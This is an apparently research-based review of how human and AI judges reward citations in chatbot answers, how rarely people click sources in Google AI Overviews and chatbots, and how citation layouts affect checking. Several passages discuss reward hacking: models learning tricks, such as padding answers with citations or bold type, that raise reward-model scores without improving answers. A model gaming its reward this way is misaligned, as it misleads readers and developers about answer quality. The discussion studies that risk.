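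Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 SciArena votes that had a clear winner and at least one citation in each answer. Their statistical model considers several features at once, including the length of the answer and how much of its content is missing from the other answer. It also separates the number of citations from their diversity, which they define as

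diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2. An answer that cites one paper four times has a diversity of 0, although it has just as many citations.

Hou and colleagues report a preference for answers with more diverse citations but fewer overall. An increase of one standard deviation in citation diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

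The negative figure for citation count holds source diversity constant, so it applies largely to answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. Adding a new source usually increases both diversity and the number of citations. If an answer is one standard deviation higher on both, the combined effect is a loss of about 1.8 points.

In ResearchQA, the second dataset that Hou and colleagues examined, the same sum is a gain of about 5 points, because diversity added 11.7 points and the number of citations subtracted 6.5. Mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, such as a number with no entry, subtracted 10.1 points. However, these figures come from only 169 comparisons, all between the same two AI models. The analysis does not separately account for which model wrote the answer, so a general preference for one model could appear as a preference for its citation habits.

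### Four AI judges

Human votes are expensive, so developers often ask a language model to choose between answers instead. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs of answers to four models. Llama, Gemma and Qwen are general-purpose models, while Skywork's developers trained it specifically to compare answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning in SciArena changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

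| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +13.5* |
| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

All four judge models favored diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did, but they differed on the number of citations. For an answer one standard deviation ahead in both diversity and number, the two effects add up to a gain of 5 to 7 points with Llama, Gemma or Qwen and a loss of about 6 points with Skywork. In ResearchQA, none of the four significantly penalized mismatched references, although the human voters clearly disliked them.

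The judges could not open the sources. To test which citation errors affected their choices, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left its text unchanged. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles reduced how often the judges chose that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Shuffling the web addresses so that they no longer matched the titles reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the drop was significant for just two judges. Yet the shuffled addresses would do the most harm to a reader checking the answer, because the links would open the wrong pages.

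### Why the votes disagree

Expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because two analyses of votes from the same site also disagree. Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect on votes in SciArena, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect. The two analyses did not use exactly the same votes, but they probably disagree more because they held different factors constant. Longer answers tend to contain more citations, so a preference for longer answers can look like a preference for citations unless the analysis controls for length.

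Answer length could affect the Search Arena result too. Length had a coefficient of 0.334, larger than the 0.209 for citations, and Miroyan and colleagues do not say that they held length constant when they estimated the citation coefficient. If voters cared about length but not about citations, a correlation of about 0.6 between the two would be enough to produce a coefficient of 0.209 for citations. Length could also explain why supporting and irrelevant citations scored alike, since a longer answer has room for more of both.

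Expertise better explains the different reactions to bad citations. The gap between the coefficients for good and bad citations was 0.31 in SciArena and 0.01 in Search Arena, a difference probably too large to be chance. Researchers may know the cited papers and recognize a poor match without opening them. SciArena also shows authors and years in the text, which makes this easier, so the format may account for part of the apparent effect of expertise. The same format makes repeated citations conspicuous, and four names and dates interrupt a sentence more than four small numerals do.

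Search Arena's users could click on the citations, and Hou and colleagues report that voters in both scientific datasets could also consult the cited sources. The trained researchers may have done so more often, but none of these analyses includes data on whether voters opened a source.

The type of question does not explain the results well either. In Search Arena, citations helped most on analysis questions, which resemble the questions researchers ask about scientific literature. On that basis, SciArena's voters should have especially favored citations.

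Voting may also make people more sensitive to how many citations an answer has. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants trusted answers with one citation as much as answers with five, but each participant saw the same number of citations throughout. A voter sees both answers together and can choose the one with more sources when they seem about equally good.

### Could votes teach models to add citations?

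*AutoRule* (2025) outlines the usual way of training a model on human preferences. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They use votes to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. With direct preference optimization (DPO), developers skip the reward model and train the first model directly on the pairs of answers.

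A reward model commonly uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score *r* for each answer in place of a strength for each AI model. Training minimizes

loss = −log [1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)))]

The loss shrinks as the reward model scores the chosen answer further above the rejected one, regardless of why people chose it. If the chosen answers tend to have more citations, the reward model can learn to score answers higher for having citations.

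Developers already collect votes on answers with citations. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) learned grading criteria from the choices of 16 annotators, who compared pairs of research reports with their citations visible. Written criteria can also reward the mere presence of a citation. Some criteria in *ResearchQA* (2025) check only whether an answer cites a particular study.

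The risk of models padding answers with citations depends on whose votes a developer uses in training. If a reward model learned exactly the preferences in Search Arena, an irrelevant citation would raise an answer's score about 96% as much as a supporting one (0.273 divided by 0.285), and it is much easier to produce. Training would then do little to encourage a model to look for better sources. A reward model that learned the researchers' preferences would instead penalize irrelevant citations, and one that scored answers as Skywork does would discourage any long list of citations.

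Search Arena and SciArena cannot show whether training on votes makes models pad their answers with citations, because both studies collected and analyzed votes without training a model on them. A reward model might learn to favor length and ignore citations, or a developer might use other rewards that outweigh both. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same votes, adjusting the votes for one copy to remove the advantage of citations. It would then compare how many citations each copy writes and how many of the cited pages support the claims they are cited for. No published study appears to have done this.

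The closest test concerns bold type and lists, not citations. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on about 70,000 pairs of answers without these formats, plus a few pairs in which only the chosen answer had the format. When these biased pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model scored an answer with a list above the same answer without one in 77.5% of comparisons, up from 51%. For bold type, the share rose from 57.5% to 88%. Language models trained with the biased reward models used more bold type and lists, especially when they kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training.

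This shows that a slight preference in the votes can become a strong bias in the model, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training with links or citations. They did test existing AI judges on pairs of answers that were identical except for the links. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with links 87% of the time, while the reward model ArmoRM chose it only 27% of the time. In a separate set of votes from a general chatbot site, people did not prefer answers with links.

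Some evidence also suggests that training can change which sentences a model picks as needing citations. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. They trained five models on these choices using DPO. The models' agreement with people rose by an average of 5.76% relative to the untrained models, but it fell slightly for two of the five, including the largest Llama model. The models only chose between sentences, so the experiment does not show whether they would include more citations in their answers.

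If padding did appear, new votes might not be enough to stop it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which covers counseling and creative writing, language models learned tricks that raised their scores without improving their answers. Retraining the reward model on examples of these tricks did not prevent them. Penalties that the researchers updated during training worked better, but could address a trick only after it had appeared. A similar penalty for citations would have to check whether the cited page supports the claim, which none of the four AI judges could do.

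## What people click in Google's AI summaries and in chatbots

Participants in the trust experiments were paid to rate answers, and the collections of votes do not show whether anyone opened a source. Browsing records are closer to everyday behavior because they cover people searching for their own reasons. In these records, people click on sources in Google's AI Overviews roughly one to three times for every hundred searches that show an Overview. They also click less on the ordinary results when an Overview appears. It is harder to establish why they click so little, and Google disputes part of the evidence.

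### One month of searches by 900 Americans

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults. The participants came from a panel that Ipsos recruits by postal address to resemble the population, and they installed tracking software on their own devices. In March 2025 they made about 2.5 million page visits, including 91,121 to Google search pages.

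The researchers inferred clicks from the order of the pages people visited. On 10 and 11 April they collected the results page for every search in the records, with the text of any AI Overview and up to three of its sources. If the next address a person visited matched one of those sources, the researchers counted it as a click in the overview, and if it matched a link in the search results, as a click on an ordinary result.

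About 18% of the searches produced an overview. The table gives shares of visits to results pages.

| What people did next | Pages without an overview | Pages with an overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 15% | 8% |
| Clicked on a source in the overview | not applicable | 1% |
| Ended the browsing session | 16% | 26% |

The 1% figure could be too low or too high. On a desktop screen, an overview displayed at most three sources until the user asked for more. The researchers could not recognize clicks on a fourth or fifth source, and would have counted them as clicks on ordinary results or as departures to other sites. Google may also often list the same page in both the overview and the ordinary results. The address alone does not show which link someone used, so the researchers may have counted some clicks on ordinary results as clicks on the overview.

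The delay in collecting the results pages adds another source of error. Google may have shown an overview in April for a search that had none in March, or the reverse. Such mistakes put some pages in the wrong group, which would normally make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was.

A more serious problem is that Google does not choose at random which searches get an overview. Long queries and questions get them more often, and people might click less after such searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues therefore ran a regression that adjusts for the form of the query and each person's habits. Overviews were still associated with fewer clicks. For very short queries, the odds of a click were about half as high with an overview (*e*^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). The association was weaker for longer queries. If the model uses a plain word count, its coefficients imply that the odds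 for a ten-word question with a noun and a verb were only about a fifth lower. Chapekis and colleagues do not claim that overviews caused these differences, since they only observed what people did.

### Hiding the overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect directly in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they used Prolific to recruit 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and paid them to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension recorded every search and click. For a randomly chosen group of 374, it also deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query.

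More than 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure. This matters because people who knew what the experiment was about might have searched differently.

The extension detected when Google tried to show an overview, even if the extension then hid it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without an overview. The table, from their April 2026 draft, shows clicks to outside websites per search, excluding advertisements.

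| Kind of search | Control group | Group with overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups clicked about equally often there. PPC Land reported that a June revision with slightly fewer searches changed the first row to 0.37 and 0.62, a reduction of 39.8%. The share of these searches that ended without a visit to an outside site rose from 54% to 73%.

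These figures also help separate the effect of overviews from the effect of the kinds of searches that get them. In the control group, searches with an overview led to 0.25 fewer clicks than searches without one. When the overviews were hidden, that gap shrank to 0.05. The kind of search therefore explains perhaps a fifth of the original gap, and the overview explains the rest. *Surviving the clickpocalypse*, an analysis by the marketing vendor Scrunch, instead attributes most of the gap in news searches to the kinds of searches that get overviews. News may be unusual, but Scrunch did not assign the overviews at random.

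After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the treatments, removing overviews for the people who had seen them and restoring them for the others. About 60% of participants had kept the extension. Sen told Seufert in an interview, in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that the effect appeared again in the new groups.

#### How many of the clicks went to cited sources

Most of the remaining clicks went to ordinary results. Radsch (2026), an advocate who directs a media policy center, writes in the commentary *No Cure Without Evidence?* that links inside the overviews supplied about 7% of outbound clicks on searches that showed an overview. Agarwal and Sen put the share at about 8% in their own article. At 0.37 clicks per search, either figure means just under three clicks on a cited source for every hundred searches with an overview.

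This share can't be compared directly with Pew's 1%, which is a share of visits rather than clicks, although Sen told Seufert that it was higher. If 1% of visits in the Pew study led to a cited source and 8% to an ordinary result, cited sources received about a ninth of all clicks on results, which is close to Agarwal and Sen's figure. Cited sources got more clicks per search in the experiment because people there clicked more on everything. They were active desktop users, and the extension counted every click, not just the next page visited.

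Clicks on the sources cited in Google's AI overviews replaced roughly a tenth of the clicks that other results lost. People made 0.62 clicks per search without the overviews. With them, people made about 0.34 clicks per search on other results and 0.03 on cited sources.

#### Whether the lost clicks mattered

Losing a click to an AI overview may not matter much if the person would have seen at once that the page was useless and gone back. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* notes that Google has described the lost traffic in much the same way without publishing data.

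In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared what people did after clicking. They measured how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often a visit ended within ten seconds with no further activity, and how long people stayed on the page. PPC Land reported that none of these measures differed meaningfully between the groups.

This comparison is less sensitive than it looks, because most of the clicks in the group without overviews would have happened anyway. If *s* is the share of clicks that overviews remove, and *b* is the share of visits that end quickly, then

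*b*(overviews hidden) − *b*(overviews shown) = *s* × [*b*(lost clicks) − *b*(remaining clicks)]

With *s* at about 0.4, lost clicks that were ten percentage points more likely to end quickly would raise the group's average by only four points, so a modest difference in quality could go undetected. But if the overviews had mainly removed worthless visits, the averages should have differed noticeably, and they did not. People would probably have read something on many of the lost visits.

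### A second experiment, with lower trust

In August 2026, Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa published a separate preregistered experiment with 1,100 people who used Google in their everyday browsing. One group lost both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Another used only AI Mode, for one week according to Dobler (2026) in *Studie*. Lazuk (2026) reports in *Examining New Research*, a summary for search marketers, that removing the AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, while using only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points.

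The first result agrees well with Agarwal and Sen's. In their April draft, hiding the overviews raised the share of all searches, including those without overviews, that led to at least one outside click from 40% to 50%. The two experiments differ more on AI Mode, where Agarwal and Sen found a fall of about ten points. But they counted a whole conversation as one search, so a single search could include clicks that followed several different questions. Many participants also left their AI Mode group or installed tools to get around it, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Agarwal and Sen treat that part of their experiment as exploratory.

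In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, people who had only AI Mode also reported less trust in the information they found on Google. They were less satisfied and felt less in control, and some complained that they saw fewer sources or had trouble reaching particular websites. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. A low click rate can therefore accompany low trust, so leaving a source unopened doesn't necessarily show confidence in the answer.

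### Clicks in chatbots

There is much less evidence about chatbots. ChatGPT sent 1.2 billion visits to publishers' sites between September and November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Similarweb cited by AdExchanger. But we can't calculate how often people checked sources without knowing how many answers or citations they saw.

Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 undergraduates use nine systems in their cataloging study. They gave the students questions, such as why leaves change color in different regions, and asked them to study each answer and judge its accuracy. They did not mention references to the students. ChatGPT had the highest rates of students hovering over references (about 22%) and clicking on them (about 12%). Ouyang and Narechania do not say what these are percentages of, so they could refer to answers or to individual references.

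On every system, people hovered more often than they clicked. A hover card takes less effort to open than a page, and the publisher's name may be enough for some readers. The hover rate is close to that in Ding and colleagues' citation experiment, where people hovered over a citation in about one answer in ten.

Twelve students are too few to rank nine products. The low rates are more informative because these students had to judge whether each answer was accurate, while an ordinary user may have no reason to doubt it. Most of the time, the students made that judgment without opening anything. They gave most systems more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, even some with poor references. Ouyang and Narechania conclude that the students relied on whether an answer sounded plausible.

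### What people say they click

People say they click more often than this. In the six-country survey for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often click through to the sources.

Even on a cautious reading, that answer implies a much higher click rate than the rate in the logs. If "often" meant only three searches in ten, and everybody else never clicked, the average would still be 10% of searches. That is at least three times the rate Agarwal and Sen recorded, and ten times the rate Chapekis and colleagues found.

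Some of the gap could arise because the survey counts people and the log counts searches. Someone who makes fifty searches a day and opens nothing counts the same in a survey as someone who makes one search and reads every source, but adds far more searches to a log. People also tend to remember searches that mattered to them, such as one about a symptom or a large purchase, and may well have opened a source for those. Some respondents probably also give the answer that makes them sound careful. The survey covered different countries and several products, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a company that wants to know how often its users check sources should count clicks instead of asking them.

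### An older baseline

Low click rates on citations predate AI summaries and chatbots. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues logged a month of readers' interactions with references on English Wikipedia. Readers clicked on a reference in about 0.3% of page views overall and about 0.6% on desktop.

By that standard, one to three clicks per hundred overviews is fairly high. But the comparison favors Google, because people on a results page are often looking for a website to visit, while Wikipedia readers are usually already where they wanted to be. An overview also shows a few sources next to a short text, whereas a long Wikipedia article may have hundreds of footnotes at the bottom.

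Not clicking also has different consequences on Wikipedia and in chatbots. If the one reader in 300 who opens a Wikipedia reference finds that it doesn't support the article, they can correct the sentence for everyone who comes later. A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each person, so a reader who finds a bad citation there mostly helps only themselves.

Wikipedia readers clicked on references more often in short and low-quality articles. This suggests that many of them were looking for information the article lacked, not checking what it said. People probably click links in AI answers for both reasons too, in which case even the low click rates above overstate how often they verify a claim.

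### What a missing click means

The most obvious explanation for people not clicking is that the summary gave them what they needed. Google gives the example of someone searching for the date of the next full moon, who has little reason to open a page after seeing the answer. Lazuk lists "good abandonment", meaning searches in which people get what they need without visiting a website, among the terms in the paper by Wang and colleagues. Pew found that people were more likely to stop browsing after an overview, which fits this explanation, but people also stop when they give up.

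In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, however, hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied. Both groups rated Google at about 4 out of 5 on overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. The ordinary results seem to have met people's needs about as well as the overviews did. Agarwal told Seufert that the survey came at the end of two weeks and could have missed small gains in convenience that people had forgotten.

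Trust may explain some of the missing clicks. Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information on a five-point scale. Among those who saw overviews as usual, people who gave ratings of 4 or 5 made 0.098 fewer clicks per search than the others. When the extension hid the overviews, the gap was only about 0.02. This pattern would appear if people who trust AI accepted the summary and skipped the sources, but the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant (0.076, with a standard error of 0.054). The result is clearer for comfort with AI tools, where the gap was 0.141 with overviews and 0.013 without them. Comfort is not quite the same as trust, since a person may be good at getting what they need from a summary without believing all of it.

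Attention also affects whether people click. Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page. Agarwal suggested to Seufert that people take whatever is in the most prominent spot and don't miss it when it is gone. If so, many readers leave sources unopened because they never think about checking them, not because they trust the answer or decide not to check. But Google chose the positions, and people clicked about twice as often when the overview was lower down, which suggests that those were different kinds of searches to begin with.

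Counting citation clicks misses some of the ways people check an answer. In the Pew data, people who saw a page with an overview clicked an ordinary result eight times as often as a cited source, and some of the clicks on ordinary results may have been attempts to verify the summary. A reader who doubts an answer can also search again or ask someone. Scrunch reports that people who discussed news with an AI assistant were 20.5 percentage points more likely to visit a news site in the following week than people who had discussed something else. It also reports that only 1.1% of the news visits after such conversations came directly through the assistant's links. But people who talk to a chatbot about the news probably follow the news anyway, so few of these visits may have been attempts to check its answers.

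People who leave an AI answer may do so mainly to check it. In *The Funnels New Gatekeeper* (2026), a usability study by the marketing agency Citation Labs, participants chose products using AI Mode or ordinary search. In AI Mode, 64% of participants clicked on nothing, and 74% of their shortlists came straight from the AI's answer. Those who opened a website mostly wanted to confirm a choice they had already accepted, though such a check can still catch an error. Users of ordinary search opened websites earlier, to find and compare options.

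Whatever the reason, an unopened page cannot correct anybody's opinion of an answer. In the formula for discrimination given earlier, *D* = *c*(*h* − *l*), a checking rate of 3% and a four-point difference between the ratings of people who found a good source and those who found a bad one give

*D* = 0.03 × 4 = 0.12

At Pew's rate of 1%, the result is 0.04. Readers click so rarely that most of the help they get from citations must come from what they can see without clicking.

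### Google's reply

Google rejects the claim that its summaries have sharply reduced traffic to the web. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, the company attributes reports of such a drop to flawed methods, isolated examples, or declines that began before the AI features arrived. It says people now search more, ask longer questions, see more links, and still click when they want to learn more. Google separately said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported.

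The complaint about method has some merit, because Pew's researchers reconstructed the results pages weeks later and could not control which searches got overviews. The two experiments have neither problem, and both found that overviews or AI features reduce clicks. Pew's regression also offers some support for Google's point about longer questions, since the association between overviews and fewer clicks was weaker for those questions.

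The claim that people search more fits the evidence less well. Agarwal and Sen found no significant difference in the number of searches, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. Any increase did not make up for the lost clicks. On searches for which Google produced an overview, people in the control group made about 16 clicks each to outside sites over two weeks, and people with overviews hidden made about 7.6 more. These totals include clicks from any additional searches.

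More links on the page did not lead to more visits overall. Google has data on billions of searches and could settle much of the dispute by publishing click rates for its citations. Radsch and other critics have asked for this data in various forms.

### The redesigned links

Google made its source links more prominent and added hover previews in February and May 2026, but nobody has yet published good evidence of whether people now click on the links more. Agarwal told Seufert that the effect is still unknown. His data collection ended on 10 February 2026, so his results describe essentially the older design.

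Other changes may have worked against the new links. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) reports that since January, pressing "Show more" in an overview has opened a separate screen that covers the ordinary results, and follow-up questions have led into AI Mode. *The AI Overview Just Swallowed the SERP*, a post on a marketing software company's blog, reports that in August some overviews began to expand into AI Mode answers as soon as the page loaded. These changes may make it harder for readers to reach pages the overview doesn't cite, even though the cited sources may now be easier to open.

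Trends in overall traffic cannot separate these effects. For search terms with AI Overviews, the share of searches without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to figures from the marketing company Semrush in AdExchanger. This drop came before the redesigns. The set of searches with overviews was also changing, so the October figure may include more searches that usually lead to a click.

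A browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's could test the new links by restoring the old design for a random half of users. It could also record hovers, which are missing from the Pew panel data and the experiments' published results. If people read the previews and decide they have seen enough, the redesign could increase checking even if clicks don't rise.

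## Four layouts for the same sources

Commercial products differ in too many ways for click records to show how much layout matters. The nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania cataloged, for example, also used different AI models and cited different numbers of pages. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) reports an experiment in which everyone used the same model and could see the same details about each source, and only the display varied. The display strongly affected how people handled the sources but had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot.

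### An essay with compulsory citations

He and Liu recruited 372 people through Prolific, balancing the sample by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each participant wrote a short argumentative essay on whether the US government should provide universal health care, regulate social media more strictly to curb misinformation, or permit gene editing that children would inherit. A chatbot filled three quarters of the screen, and a text editor filled the rest. The chatbot used Perplexity's sonar-pro model, which searched the web and cited what it found. He and Liu instructed it to present several viewpoints, keep answers under 400 words, and leave the writing to the participant.

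Participants could submit the essay once they had written at least 50 words, exchanged four rounds of messages with the chatbot, and cited four different sources. They could drag a source into the essay or type its number. Most did little more than the minimum, and 61% stopped after the fourth round.

Before starting, everyone watched a video about their layout and how to use it to check sources. The continue button did not work until the video ended.

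### Visibility and accessibility

All four layouts had clickable citation markers in the text and a card for each source with the page's title, the site's name and icon, and a short extract. He and Liu arranged the layouts along two dimensions, visibility and accessibility. Visibility is whether the source details are displayed without the reader doing anything. Accessibility, in their narrow sense, is how close the details are to the marker.

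| | Details away from the marker | Details next to the marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden at first** | Collapsible list | Hover card |
| **Always on display** | Footer | Aligned sidebar |

The collapsible list opened from a "Used Sources" button above the answer. The footer showed every card below the answer. The sidebar showed every card beside the answer, vertically aligned as closely as possible with the sentence that cited it.

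Lining up the cards takes some calculation, because a card is taller than a line of text and two citations in one sentence would make their cards overlap. The program chooses the positions *y*ᵢ that minimize

Σ *w*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ)²

while keeping a gap between cards. Here *t*ᵢ is the ideal height of card *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight, which is greatest near the middle of the screen. If an answer cites a source repeatedly, the ideal height is an average in which the second mention counts 55% as much as the first, and the third 30%.

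The two dimensions do not capture every difference between the layouts. A hover card is closer to the marker than a collapsible list, and it also takes less effort to open, because the reader only has to move the pointer. So the experiment cannot separate the effects of distance and effort.

### Hovering, opening and citing

The table gives averages per participant. The layouts differed significantly on every measure except the last.

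| | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Aligned sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over source cards | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Hovers over citation markers | 18.2 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Openings of a source | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total reading time (seconds) | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The gap between 33 card hovers in the sidebar and 6 with hover cards exaggerates the difference in attention. In the hover card layout, people opened a card by pointing at its marker, so the 16.6 marker hovers are a better count of previews. People can read a sidebar card without hovering over it, and their pointer may cross it on the way to something else.

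Openings are easier to interpret. The chatbot showed each participant about 26 citations over the whole conversation, so the openings amount to about 17% of citations with the collapsible list, 10% with the sidebar, 9% with the footer and 5% with hover cards. The share of citations that people opened may be lower, because they could open the same page twice. In every layout, participants averaged less than one opening per round.

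He and Liu suggest that deliberately expanding the collapsible list commits people to reading. But about nine in ten source openings in that layout came from clicking markers in the text, not cards in the expanded list. A simpler explanation is that people clicked to find out what a source was, which a hover card would have shown them without a click.

A few people probably did much of the reading, since the standard deviations of the reading times are about twice the averages or more. He and Liu report that the average reading session was shortest with hover cards, at 7 seconds, and suggest that hovering may fragment attention. But that average probably includes zeros for people who opened nothing. Dividing total reading time by total openings gives about 18 seconds for hover cards and 15 for the collapsible list. Hover cards seem to have made people open pages less often without shortening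 the time they spent on each one.

Participants also cited many pages they had never opened, even though they had just watched a video about checking sources. With hover cards, they made 5.4 citations on average but opened a source 1.2 times. Even if they cited every page they opened, and cited each page only once, more than three quarters of their citations were to unopened pages. The same calculation for the sidebar gives just over half.

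An earlier experiment suggests that people open sources even less often when they don't have to cite them. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) gave 394 people much the same essay task but didn't require a set number of citations. Participants clicked on sources an average of 0.85 times with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with hover cards, roughly a fifth and a quarter of the later figures, respectively. The two experiments recruited people somewhat differently, so the citation requirement may not explain the whole difference.

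### Workflow against checking

To see how sources fitted into the writing, He and Liu sorted the recorded actions into five kinds: exploring citations, reading sources, citing, writing and prompting the chatbot. They then calculated how often each kind of action directly followed another:

*P*(next action is *j* | current action is *i*) = (number of times *j* follows *i*) / (number of times any action follows *i*)

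People using hover cards went straight from citing to writing 39% of the time, while those using the sidebar went from citing back to exploring sources 50% of the time. Sidebar users also went from writing to exploring 52% of the time, compared with 32% for users of the collapsible list. He and Liu conclude that hover cards support a smooth workflow, while the sidebar interrupts it and encourages checking.

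There is fairly good evidence that hover cards made for a smooth workflow. People who had them worked in the editor in 8.5 separate spells, compared with roughly 11 or 12 in the other layouts, which suggests fewer interruptions. They also opened the fewest sources, so the smoother workflow may have meant less reading.

The evidence that the sidebar encourages checking is weaker, because hovering over a card counts as exploring it. Someone whose pointer strays across a card between two sentences would appear to be checking. There is also little evidence that the sidebar has drawbacks. Typing time was nearly the same in all four layouts, at around five minutes, and the sidebar did not significantly increase the workload people reported.

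### No detectable change in trust

After the task, participants used seven-point scales to rate whether they would trust the chatbot's information in a real essay, whether its citations were trustworthy, and whether its help was reliable. Layout had no significant effect on trust, the perceived transparency of the sources, or participants' confidence in their own essays.

He and Liu call this a "design safety zone", in which designers can add friction without losing users' trust. The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. The trust coefficients imply only small differences between the layouts at 26 citations, but a rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of a standard deviation either way. He and Liu could therefore have missed a layout effect larger than the effect of adding links to a plain answer, which raised trust by only 0.08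 standard deviations in the MIT experiment described earlier.

Everyone in the January experiment saw sources, so it cannot show whether any layout raised trust compared with no citations. The earlier experiment had a group without sources, and He and Liu found no significant difference in perceived credibility between that group and those shown any of the layouts. But their statistical model held hovers and clicks constant, which could hide any effect the layouts had by changing how much people hovered and clicked.

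In that experiment, the sidebar did increase agreement with the policy under discussion. The estimated increase is 1.89 for an answer with no citations and falls by 0.06 with each citation shown. He and Liu treat the decline as zero because it was not statistically significant. If the decline is real, little of the effect would remain at 26 citations.

A display may be more likely to change trust when it gives readers new information. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that breaks an answer into claims, matches them with evidence from scientific papers, and marks claims without support. Among 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, average trust in the language model fell from 4.22 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with this interface, on a seven-point scale. Yet their reliance on the model did not fall, as they edited its draft text no more than they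 did with ordinary citations. Over half complained about the time limit of roughly 20 minutes, and participants rated the new interface as less usable.

### Where the sidebar overtakes the list

He and Liu used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to score the essays on six critical-thinking skills, such as synthesizing sources and evaluating evidence. The sidebar's advantage depended on how many citations the chatbot had shown. For synthesis, the estimated difference between the sidebar and the collapsible list is

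difference = −1.53 + 0.07*C*

where *C* is the number of citations shown. The sidebar starts behind and gains 0.07 with each citation, so it draws level when

*C* = 1.53 / 0.07 ≈ 22

At 10 citations the difference is −0.83, and at 40 it is +1.27. These are probably log-odds, a scale on which a difference of 0.69 doubles the odds of a higher score. He and Liu suggest that dividing attention between the text and a side panel is not worthwhile for a few sources, but that with many sources the panel acts as an external memory.

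The 22 citations are the total for a whole conversation, or four to five per answer. This number is the point where two estimated lines cross, not a threshold at which people begin to think differently. Rounding the coefficients could by itself put the crossing anywhere from 20 to 24, and the statistical uncertainty is larger. The crossing also varies by skill, from about 16 citations for using facts over opinions to 25 for avoiding logical fallacies.

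The average session had about 26 citations, so most people were near the crossing point. At 26 citations, the estimated advantage in synthesis is only 0.29, too small for a study of this size to distinguish from zero, so the sidebar did not produce clearly better essays overall.

He and Liu say the sidebar reduced the harm of information overload, but they found little sign of such harm. With the collapsible list, more citations were associated with significantly lower scores on only one skill, avoiding fallacies. Their evidence for an improvement with the sidebar is stronger than their evidence for a decline from information overload.

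The number of citations was also not randomly assigned. People who asked the chatbot more questions saw more citations, and they may have differed in other ways from people who stopped at four rounds. The sidebar and collapsible groups had the widest spread in citation counts, so a few very long conversations could have changed the slopes of both lines. An experiment that assigned the number at random could rule this out.

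Another concern is that He and Liu made many comparisons. They tested 24 interactions between layout and citation count on the essay scores, and seven were significant at the 5% level. Chance would produce about one, but the scores overlap, so the seven findings are not independent. The result for synthesis has a *p* value between 0.001 and 0.01, so it may not pass a strict correction for 24 tests, which would require about 0.002. The ratings are weaker evidence. Only three of the 42 coefficients for layout were significant, about one more than chance would produce. Two of those three are the basis for their finding that people considered the sidebar less useful when there were few citations.

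### Scores from a language model

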